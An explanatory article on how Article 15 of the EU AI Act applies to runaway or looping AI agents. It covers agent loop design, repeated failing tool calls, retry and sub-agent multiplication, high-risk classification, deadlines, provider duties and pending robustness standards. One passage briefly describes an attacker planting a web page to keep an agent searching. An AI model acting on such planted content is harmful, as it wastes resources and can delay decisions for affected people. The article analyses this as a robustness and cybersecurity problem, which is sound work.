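# Article 15 of the EU AI Act and protection against runaway or looping AI agents

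## What Article 15 says and how an agent can run away

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, calling a tool such as a web search or payment service, and reading the result. A runaway agent continues well past the point where its task warrants it. For example, it may call a broken tool over and over, or keep searching after it has found the answer. This runs up costs, and the agent may repeat actions that affect people.

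The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term has no legal definition, but the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents. A high-risk agent will therefore have to meet Article 15 from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### The agent's cycle

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called a harness or runner, turns it into an agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model's output contains either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as the name of a search function and the words to search for. If it contains a request, the program runs the tool, adds the request and result to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model.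 One pass through this cycle is a step (vendors mostly say "turn"), and everything from the user's request to the final stop is a run.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a sample run in which an agent is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent first runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files. In the third step, it edits one of those files and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth output reports success without a tool call, and the run ends there.

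The program stopped because the fourth output contained no request for a tool. It did not check that the tests had passed, and it would also have stopped if the model had wrongly reported success at step two. GitHub's *The agent loop*, a guide to the company's command-line coding agent, calls the program "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop". OpenAI's *Running agents* gives much the same rule. The loop continues after a tool call or a hand-off to another agent, and ends when the model gives a final answer with no tool work left.

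This design makes sense because nobody knows beforehand how many steps a task needs. A question about which files exist may take one or two, while a large rewrite may take dozens. But it also means that a statistical model's output determines when the loop stops. Anthropic's development kit lets developers limit steps and spending, but both limits are off by default. Without them, according to Anthropic, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

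*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from the open-source project bisheng, where a loop continues for as long as the model's stated reason for finishing is either empty or "tool_calls". Each pass calls the model and, if the model has requested a web search, adds two messages to the history. The code contains a `break` statement, but it only exits a smaller loop inside the main one. The main loop has no counter or time limit to stop it, so whether it ends depends entirely on the model's output.

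Some programs prompt the model to continue after it stops. In the autopilot mode of GitHub's agent, if the model stops without calling the tool that marks the task as complete, the program inserts a message telling it to carry on, and the cycle restarts. The message also tells the model to try to resolve an error rather than declare the task complete. This is sensible for agents that give up early, but it is the wrong instruction when the error is permanent.

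The cost of a run also grows faster than its number of steps, because every model call includes the history so far. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), then step *n* sends about *nk* tokens, and a run of *n* steps sends *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in all. At 1,000 tokens a step, a 20-step run sends 210,000 input tokens and a 200-step run sends 20.1 million, nearly a hundred times as many. The totals are lower if the program shortens the history along the way.

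### From one failing tool to an execution loop

In an execution loop, an agent repeats steps without making progress towards its goal. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a developer's proposal for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The model receives a description of the tool that can specify the date format but not this rule. The run then goes as follows.

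1. The model requests a booking for 12/12/2024, a date already past. The tool's server returns the error "Invalid params".
2. The connecting software handles the error itself, so the explanation never reaches the model. The model's next output requests another past date.
3. The server returns the same error, the model has learned nothing new, and another request of the same kind follows.

No single step here looks wrong. Each output contains a tool request, so the program continues as designed. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor typically sent the same request three times in this situation.

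The protocol's maintainers accepted the suggested remedy of telling the model why its request failed ("Dates must be in the future", with today's date) so that it can correct the next one. This helps when the model can fix the mistake, but not when, for example, a weather service is down. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* uses this example, in which its model Claude should tell the user that the service is unavailable. According to the same guide, Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections and then apologise, but this is only its usual behaviour and no code enforces it.

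### Three forms of running away

Repeating the same step is the easiest form to recognise. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether an error message in the history makes six small language models less likely to repeat a failed tool call. Each model received the same situation twice, once before a call that would fail and once with the failed call and its error message in the history. The probability of making the failed call, measured over a fixed set of four possible actions, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect, 83%, came from the presence of the call's text in the history, which the models tended to copy whether or not the accompanying message reported a failure. Deleting the failed attempt did not prevent repetition, because it restored the history that had led to the failed call, and a model that always picks its most likely output then picks the same call again.

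Those models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial agents use, and the copying effect weakened as they grew, so the figures do not apply to commercial agents. The behaviour also occurs in larger models. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested agents running on Google's Gemini-3-Flash on two question-answering benchmarks. Agents that chose one step at a time made at least one identical repeated call in 30–45% of tasks, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% for agents that planned further ahead.

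A single repeated call does not make an agent a runaway, since retrying after a network error is good practice. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted only cases where an agent called the same tool with the same arguments for three or more steps in a row, and found them in 12.4% of one model's test runs. The agent often gave up shortly after the repetition, so many of these loops ended by themselves.

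An agent can also keep taking new steps without getting closer to completing its task. For example, it may search, read, search for something slightly different, and read again. *Sentry* (2026), which sorts agent failures into categories, lists exploring without useful progress, gathering information after there is already enough, and failing to terminate at the right time. A check for identical calls does not detect this behavior. Inspecting the program beforehand may not help either, because purely semantic lack of progress cannot be inferred from source code, and Hou and colleagues exclude it from their code scanner for that reason.

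Wandering is hard to measure and to catch because somebody has to judge what progress would have been. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, more tool calls went with slightly less success (a correlation of −0.18). This is weak evidence, since hard tasks probably take more calls and fail more often anyway. Wandering seems most likely with open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase", Anthropic's example of a prompt that can run long, because they have no natural end.

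The third form is multiplication, in which one task sets off a growing number of calls or agents. Retries can cause this. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes retry functions that come with several agent frameworks, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If three layers of a system (the network client, the tool's wrapper and the agent itself) each make one attempt and three retries, one failing operation produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests, even though each layer's own limit is low.

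The other way an agent can run away is by starting sub-agents. Many agents can do this to hand off part of their work. In the design in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the parent agent chooses how many to start, so the cost depends on that choice. If sub-agents can start their own, the number can grow without limit. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes allowing only three levels and stopping each child after 30 minutes because it may fail to terminate. The total also depends on how many sub-agents each agent may start. If each may start ten, three levels can still hold 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents.

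*SPOQ* (2026) reports that one runaway coding agent cost about $15 before anyone noticed, and extrapolates that ten or more running in parallel could cost over $100 an hour. Larger losses also occur. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns, whose causes included retry loops and uncontrolled delegation.

The three forms can occur together in practice. For example, a parent agent may wander and start sub-agents, each of which then repeats a failing call. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because a safeguard against one may miss the others.

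### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page carries the adopted text, which has five paragraphs.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, developers must design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The consistency requirement matters for agents because they depend on outside tools that can change or fail long after release.

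Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, rather than companies, to work with bodies such as metrology authorities (the institutions responsible for measurement) to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. It does not require them to declare other measures, such as how often an agent fails to stop.

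Paragraph 4 bears most directly on runaway agents. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Technical and organisational measures are mandatory. Technical redundancy may provide robustness, and may include "backup or fail-safe plans". The last part of the paragraph covers systems that keep learning after release and whose possibly biased outputs may become their later inputs. The Act calls this "feedback loops", which differ from an agent's execution loops.

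Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against manipulated training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

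The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) places unintended problems under paragraph 4 and deliberate ones under paragraph 5. The booking server's unhelpful error therefore falls under paragraph 4, while a web page planted to keep an agent searching would fall under paragraph 5. The same defect can allow both, because the attacker Hou and colleagues describe cannot change the code and uses only ordinary inputs such as prompts, documents and links.

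Article 15 sets requirements for AI systems, and other parts of the Act define who is responsible. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider must make sure that a high-risk system complies. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity.

The paragraph numbers used here are those of the adopted text, but some papers and websites number the paragraphs differently. INNOQ's *Article 15*, an unofficial copy, has a different sentence as paragraph 2. In a version without the paragraph on benchmarks, the resilience duty becomes paragraph 3. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, did not change the wording of Article 15, but it added rules elsewhere that can limit or replace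 parts of the duty for some systems.

None of Article 15's five paragraphs uses the word "agent", limits steps or spending, or requires detection of repetition. The closest thing to a technical control is the fail-safe plan, which the text presents as an option. The article requires a high-risk agent to cope with a tool that keeps failing, but it doesn't specify whether a limit of 20 or 200 steps would be enough, or whether a step limit is the right control. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

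## Deciding whether Article 15 applies, from when and to whom

Whether an agent is high-risk, and so subject to Article 15, depends on the use its provider intends for it, not on how many steps it can take or how much money it can waste. A builder therefore has to work out whether the agent is an AI system, whether its intended purpose is high-risk, whether the rules apply yet, and which firm counts as the provider.

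In an invented example, a software firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's language model and sells it to a large employer. For each application, the agent reads the documents, queries a database of applicants, scores the candidate and sends a reply. It handles 100,000 applications a year, with one run for each. A typical run takes 12 steps, but an application with many attachments or several possible matches in the database can take far more. About 1,000 legitimate runs a year (1%) need more than 40 steps.

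### Is the agent an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The recruitment agent clearly meets this definition because its model infers from each application what to do next and what score to give. A fixed script that emails every applicant at midnight does not meet it, because it makes no such inference.

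The European Commission counts an agent's interface as a component that turns the underlying model into a system. Article 15 applies to the whole system, so both the model and the program that runs the agent's loop have to be robust.

### The product route

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. These laws cover medical devices, for example.

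*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Systems that serve only convenience, automation or service efficiency no longer qualify, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. That exception matters for runaway agents because it depends on what happens when the system fails. An agent that drafts maintenance reports for a hospital ventilator would probably not be a safety component, but one that adjusts the ventilator's settings, and could get stuck doing so, would be.

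The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. An agent that acts as a safety component of a factory robot will instead have to meet corresponding requirements in machinery law, which the Commission must have in place by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where sector law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

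A separate provision applies to providers whose systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Providers that meet the provision's conditions are treated as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provision does not mention robustness, so providers that rely on it must still deal with accidental loops.

### The Annex III list

Annex III matters more for agents that are purely software. It lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can amend the list, but an agent whose use is not on it is not high-risk under Annex III, regardless of how much damage it could do.

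The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. News searches in early December 2026 found no report of adoption, so a builder should check for a final text before relying on the details.

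Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview. The invented agent does much the same work, so it is high-risk.

The agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter reviewed every score. Under the draft, human oversight is a legal requirement for high-risk systems, and a provider cannot use it to leave the category. The agent's output only has to appreciably influence the hiring decision, for instance by putting some applications ahead of others, even if the agent doesn't make the decision itself.

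### Exemptions, and why splitting the agent does not help

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. A system qualifies if it only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
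- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Some parts of the recruitment agent would qualify for the exemption if they were separate systems. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that acknowledges applications by email, one that organises CVs into a searchable database, and one that schedules interviews. Scoring does not qualify. It also amounts to profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or performance at work. A listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

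If the software firm split its product into four agents in the hope that only the scorer would count, the agent that queries the applicant database would still be in scope. The European Commission assesses components as one system where they together materially influence a decision about a person, and it extends this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Assessing them together makes sense for runaway behaviour, because if the database agent repeats a failing query forever, the candidate never gets a score.

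The draft is less clear about harmless agents that are merely connected to others. One passage denies the exemption to any system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a joint high-risk purpose. Read literally, this passage would remove the exemption from an agent that only sends acknowledgements as soon as it exchanged messages with another agent. The Commission probably does not mean this, because elsewhere the draft keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the assessment of a case. The first passage also refers back to the wrong paragraph, one about natural persons, so its wording may change.

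A provider that uses the exemption assesses its own system. The provider must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment and, if they disagree with it, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules.

### Agents sold for any purpose

Many firms sell agents without specifying a particular job for them. Whether such an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials, terms of service and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if the provider presents the agent in these materials as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the agent is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For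 example, a vendor whose advertisement shows the agent shortlisting job candidates would not avoid this classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service.

This reading is open to challenge. The Act ties intended purpose to the use that the provider specifies, and a vendor that never mentions recruitment has not obviously specified it. The draft also distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. But if silence were enough to avoid classification, vendors would have an incentive to describe their most capable agents as vaguely as possible. Until a court rules, a cautious vendor would either exclude the Annex III uses in all its materials or build the agent to Article 15's standard.

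### Most coding and office agents fall outside

Writing software, summarising meetings and booking travel are not on the Annex III list. Article 15 therefore does not apply to most coding and office agents, as long as their providers market them for such work and not for high-risk uses.

However, the same product can fall inside or outside Article 15 depending on what it does. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, or that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. An office agent that only assigns desks or arranges lunch breaks within a shift does not meet that description, but it would if it started giving the best assignments to whoever answers messages fastest.

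Other parts of the Act still apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and since 2 August 2026 its transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content. It also regulates the models that agents run on. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and the makers of models that do must manage risks that include agentic use. None of these rules requires the builder of a coding agent to cap the agent's steps or spending, so a firm whose coding agent runs all night on a broken test has to rely on its own controls and contracts.

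The 2026 amendments added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in Annex XIV, which lists the codes that show which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to assess. The annex does not make any agent high-risk.

### When the duty starts

Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk by the product route. Lawmakers postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Only one of the requested harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

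If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before the starting date, the Act applies to that system only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, even if only one was placed on the market or put into service before the starting date. If the software firm sells its first recruitment agent in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 15.

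Few agents are likely to stay unchanged for that long. Providers replace the underlying model, connect new tools and rewrite instructions. Any of these might count as a significant change, but the regulation gives no test for deciding. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. The regulation has replaced the 2 August 2026 cut-off for existing systems, although the draft guidelines still give that date.

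### Who carries the duty

Three firms are involved in the recruitment agent: the maker of the model, the software firm that built the agent, and the employer that uses it. The software firm is the provider, so the duty applies to it. The employer is a deployer as long as it uses the agent as sold, but it can become the provider under Article 25, as the table shows.

| What the employer does | Who is the provider |
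|---|---|
| Uses the recruitment agent as sold | The software firm |
| Puts its own name or trademark on the agent | The employer |
| Modifies the agent substantially, and it remains high-risk | The employer |
| Turns a general office agent into one that scores applicants | The employer |
| Builds its own recruitment agent on a licensed model and puts it into service under its own name | The employer |

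In the trademark case, a contract can allocate the obligations differently. It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification. For example, an employer that removes the agent's step limit cannot yet be sure whether it has become the provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The maker of the model is not the provider of the recruitment agent, but it and the software firm must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply. To protect against runaway behaviour, the agreement could usefully cover how the model signals that it has finished, how the firm can track token use during a run, and how much notice the firm gets before the model changes.

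This requirement does not cover free and open-source tools and components, but it does cover open-source general-purpose models. A firm that builds on an open-source agent framework therefore has no right to an agreement with the framework's developers. If the framework contains an unbounded loop like the one Hou and colleagues found in bisheng, the firm has to find and fix it without the developers' help.

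When a customer takes over as provider, the original provider loses that status for the specific system but must still cooperate. Under the rules the European Union adopted in 2026, the original provider has to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. For an agent, the disclosures should include any known tendency to loop.

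However, the original provider does not have to give any of this help if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class can therefore also free its vendor from helping a customer who ignores it. An employer that uses such an agent to score job applicants would be responsible for the robustness of a loop that it did not write and may not be able to inspect.

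Who makes the model and the agent also affects who enforces the duty. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the recruitment agent, the Commission's AI Office supervises it as provider. National authorities supervise a software firm that builds its agent on someone else's model, unless the agent is part of a very large online platform or search engine. In either case, national authorities also supervise an employer that only uses the agent, unless the employer belongs to the provider's group.

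## Working out what level of robustness the law demands

Once a provider knows that Article 15 applies to its agent, it has to decide how much protection against runaway behaviour is enough. The Act sets only general standards, in Articles 8, 9 and 15 and one recital, which the provider has to read together to work out what they require.

### "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible"

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Paragraph 4 seems to demand more, because moderate protection can be appropriate where the risks are moderate, but "as resilient as possible" sounds like the most protection achievable.

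The words "as possible" in Article 15 probably softened an absolute duty. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft, under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. No system could fully comply with that, since every system fails under some combination of faults.

Articles 8 and 9 also limit what "possible" can mean. Under Article 8, providers must meet the high-risk requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", taking their risk management into account. Article 9, which governs that risk management, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

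In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck treat the two phrases as one standard, so that a system has an "appropriate level" of robustness when it is "as resilient as possible", given Articles 8 and 9. On this reading, a provider has to do what is possible given the system's purpose, using methods the field generally accepts, but does not have to use every technique that exists.

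The recruitment agent shows why requiring a literal maximum of robustness would make no sense. A hard limit (a ceiling enforced by ordinary code) of one step would rule out long runs, but the agent could not read an application and then score it. A limit of 40 steps is more realistic, but it would still cut off about 1,000 legitimate runs a year. If the agent passes those applications to a recruiter who spends ten minutes on each, the limit adds about 167 hours of work a year. If the agent drops them, about 1,000 applicants get no score, and the limit may do more harm than the loops it prevents.

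Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* borrows a test from safety regulation called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A provider must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this test, a provider would struggle to justify leaving out a step limit. It takes a few lines of code, and Anthropic's development kit already includes one, which is some evidence that the field accepts it. It is less clear whether the test requires a second model that reviews every step for progress, because each review would need another model call, and the recruitment agent, at 12 steps a run, takes about 1.2 million steps a year.

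The Act does not mention ALARP, however. Article 9 refers to what is technically feasible, not what is affordable, so an authority could demand more than Teichmann's test requires. EU law's general principle of proportionality favours the provider, as does the limit to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which excludes experimental methods. Until a court decides, a provider that rejects a safeguard as too expensive should be able to show what it would have cost and how much risk it would have removed.

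### Robust in what respect, and against what

Even with the legal standard settled, "robust" is too vague to build or test against. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 sets no metrics or thresholds, and argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A provider has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. It then measures performance under normal conditions and decides how far it may fall during a disturbance.

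Tamponi and colleagues wrote mainly about models that classify or predict, but their approach also works for agents. For the recruitment agent, the aspect that has to stay stable could be that every application ends with a score or in a recruiter's queue. The disturbances could include a database that times out, an attachment that will not open, and an update to the underlying model. The provider could then set a target that an engineer can test and an authority can dispute, for example that when the database fails, 999 of 1,000 runs end within 40 steps and leave the application with a recruiter.

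In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that Article 15's concepts fit agents. Accuracy requires a clear standard for judging an output correct or incorrect, which many agent tasks lack. In their example, an agent that allocates limited housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local policy priorities, so no single allocation is clearly correct. They see a similar problem with consistency. They think robustness comes closest to what matters but is difficult to achieve in practice.

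They also describe how unevenly agents perform. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices after the company improved the models and oversight tools. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A baseline from Anthropic's offices was therefore a poor guide to how the agent would perform at the newspaper.

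The objection about accuracy is strong, but it matters less for runaway behaviour. A provider can count the steps in a run or notice 30 identical tool calls without knowing the right housing allocation. It can use ordinary runs as a baseline and look for departures from them. The objection matters more when an agent wanders, because each new search may look reasonable and someone has to judge whether it helped. Showing that an agent stopped at the right moment is therefore much harder than showing that it stops within a limit, which a provider can do quite precisely.

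### Recital 75 and the case for hard limits

Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. As an example of a technical solution for robustness, Recital 75 describes a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it detects "certain anomalies" or operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". Protection against runaway agents closely fits this description, because a limit on steps is a predetermined boundary and a loop detector looks for anomalies such as repetition or a lack of progress.

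Someone could argue that the law expects hard limits, because Article 15(4) mentions fail-safe plans without explaining them, recital 75 describes them as ways to interrupt a system safely, and courts use recitals to interpret unclear terms.

This argument goes too far, because recitals are not binding and a court cannot use one to add a duty that the article lacks. Article 15(4) itself provides only that a provider "may" use fail-safe plans, and recital 75 gives safe interruption as one example of what a solution may include. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes Article 15 as requiring fallback mechanisms, which is stricter than the text.

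The same paragraph does support a more modest argument. It makes technical and organisational measures mandatory, so a provider can choose which ones to take but must take some. For an agent that runs on a language model, a hard limit is difficult to replace. Clearer error messages and better instructions make loops less likely, but the model's output still determines when the run ends.

Ordinary redundancy does not help much either. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a police system for detecting false reports, which runs in several data centres so that a failure at one does not interrupt the service. But a second copy of the recruitment agent would send the same failing query as the first. The case for a hard limit therefore rests mainly on the binding duty in Article 15(4) and on the state of the art. Recital 75 is also good evidence that lawmakers regard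 safe interruption as an acceptable way to meet that duty.

AESIA's robustness guide, which contains this example, calls for more than the recital does. If the provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness, the system must be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way. It should alert the people responsible when robustness is at risk, and shut down automatically if none of them responds within a safe time. For agents that act, observe the result and act again, the guide also lists reachability, which concerns whether the system can reach its goals and avoid failure states. An agent stuck in an execution loop would therefore do badly on reachability.

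AESIA's guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it. But it gives a provider some idea of what a national authority may look for. A provider whose agent had no automatic stop would need to explain convincingly what it uses instead.

### Why "feedback loops" are a different problem

Article 15 uses the word "loop" only in the phrase "feedback loops". The phrase concerns bias in systems that continue to learn after release, so it does not directly regulate agents that repeat themselves. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which extracts risks from the Act's requirements, classes this risk as self-reinforcing bias.

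Suppose the software firm retrained its recruitment agent every month on the employer's hiring decisions. If the agent scored graduates of a few universities too highly, the employer would interview and hire more of them. Those hires would enter the next month's training data, and the new version would favour the same universities even more. This is a feedback loop, even though every run might finish normally in 12 steps. An agent that sends the same failing database query 500 times is in an execution loop, although it has learned nothing and may have no bias. The two loops need different safeguards, because a step limit would not correct the bias and a bias audit would not stop the repeated query.

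It is not fully clear which systems "continue to learn". Nolte and colleagues apply the provision to systems that learn online, meaning they update themselves while in use. AESIA also includes systems that the provider retrains and releases as an update. The monthly retraining in the example would count under AESIA's reading but might not under that of Nolte and colleagues.

An agent with lasting memory is harder to classify. The program saves notes from one run and adds them to the model's input in later runs, but the model itself does not change. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, count accumulating memory as "adaptiveness after deployment", a phrase from the Act's definition of an AI system. The mechanism also resembles the one in Article 15(4), because one run's output becomes another's input.

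However, Nannini and colleagues make this point about the definition, which is worded differently from Article 15(4). "Learn" could also be read too broadly. If it covered every output that returns as an input, it would cover every agent, since an agent's program sends the run's history back to the model at each step. The provision would then no longer apply only to a special group of systems.

A sensible test is whether the stored notes can change how the agent treats people in later runs. If the recruitment agent saved a note that graduates of a certain university tend to interview badly, it could mark down the next applicant from there, which is the kind of harm the provision is meant to prevent. A note that the database is slow on Mondays creates little risk of that. No authority has adopted this test, but a cautious provider would treat an agent that stores judgements about people as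 one that continues to learn.

Memory can also lead to execution loops. If the agent saves a note that a query succeeds after enough retries, later runs may retry for longer. The general duty of resilience covers that problem, whether or not memory counts as learning.

### When a runaway run is a harm the Act covers

Runaway agents are best known for wasting money, and the Act mostly does not protect firms from that. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that only these risks count when a provider works out how robust its system must be. If a run costs the software firm $500 in model fees and has no other effect, the firm has probably not breached Article 15.

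Article 15(4) seems to be better read as covering errors and faults that could harm people, not those that only waste resources. Article 8 ties the requirements to the provider's risk management, and the Act selects high-risk systems for the danger they pose to people rather than their running costs. The wording leaves some room for a broader reading, because Article 15(4) doesn't limit the kind of harm that errors and faults cause, and recital 75 covers behaviour that is harmful "or otherwise undesirable", which could include waste.

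The same run can still harm people. If the recruitment agent gets stuck on an application until the vacancy closes, the applicant loses the chance of a job. In a similar example from AESIA, the provider of a system that ranks employees for promotion measures how long each evaluation takes, because a delayed score could hurt someone's place in the ranking.

One run can also affect many people. The recruitment agent handles about 274 applications a day on average. If all runs draw on one daily budget and a single run uses it up in the morning, most of that day's applicants have to wait, even though nothing was wrong with their applications.

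Loops may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the agent mostly gets stuck on foreign diplomas because the database has no entry for the issuing university. Applicants with such diplomas would go without a score more often, and this could amount to discrimination even if every score the agent did give was fair. The provider would miss the problem if it only checked completed runs for bias. If the agent also sent a candidate's details to an outside verification service on every retry, it would be repeatedly disclosing personal data for no purpose.

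In other high-risk uses, such as the systems for prioritising emergency calls listed in Annex III, the harm can be physical. If an agent kept searching for a more exact address while a caller waited for an ambulance, ten unnecessary steps might cost only a few cents, but the delay might be fatal. The bill is therefore a poor measure of how serious a runaway run is, and a spending limit alone may not protect the people affected.

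Nobody has settled how many delayed or missing decisions are acceptable. As Teichmann notes, the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harm to fundamental rights and leaves many value judgements to developers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, the software firm has to judge what is acceptable for its recruitment agent and be ready to defend that judgement.

### The missing standard for robustness

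Harmonised standards are supposed to make this easier. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects for which it has requested standards. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their approach meets the requirements.

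The planned robustness standard has a new number, so older guides point to the wrong document. At the start of 2026, the draft prEN 18229-2 covered both accuracy and robustness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission. A public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, would follow.

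By July, prEN 18229-2 had become a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it that way and did not list a part on accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project pages of the German standards body, shows that accuracy became Part 4 and robustness became Part 5, prEN 18229-5, both with a project start date of 4 August 2026. One DIN page still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency.

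A provider who needs the standard on runaway behaviour should therefore search for prEN 18229-5. DIN's entry gives a start date and a responsible committee but no draft. The working group can presumably reuse material from the old Part 2.

The Commission has so far cited only one standard from this programme, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to develop and check its systems, and gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. A firm could follow it and still release an agent with a badly chosen step limit.

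EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the robustness standard might take. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. According to ETUC, the draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. The Commission cited the standard about nine months after the enquiry closed. If the robustness standard takes as long, its enquiry must close by about the beginning of March 2027 for the Commission to cite it before the recruitment agent's deadline of 2 December 2027.

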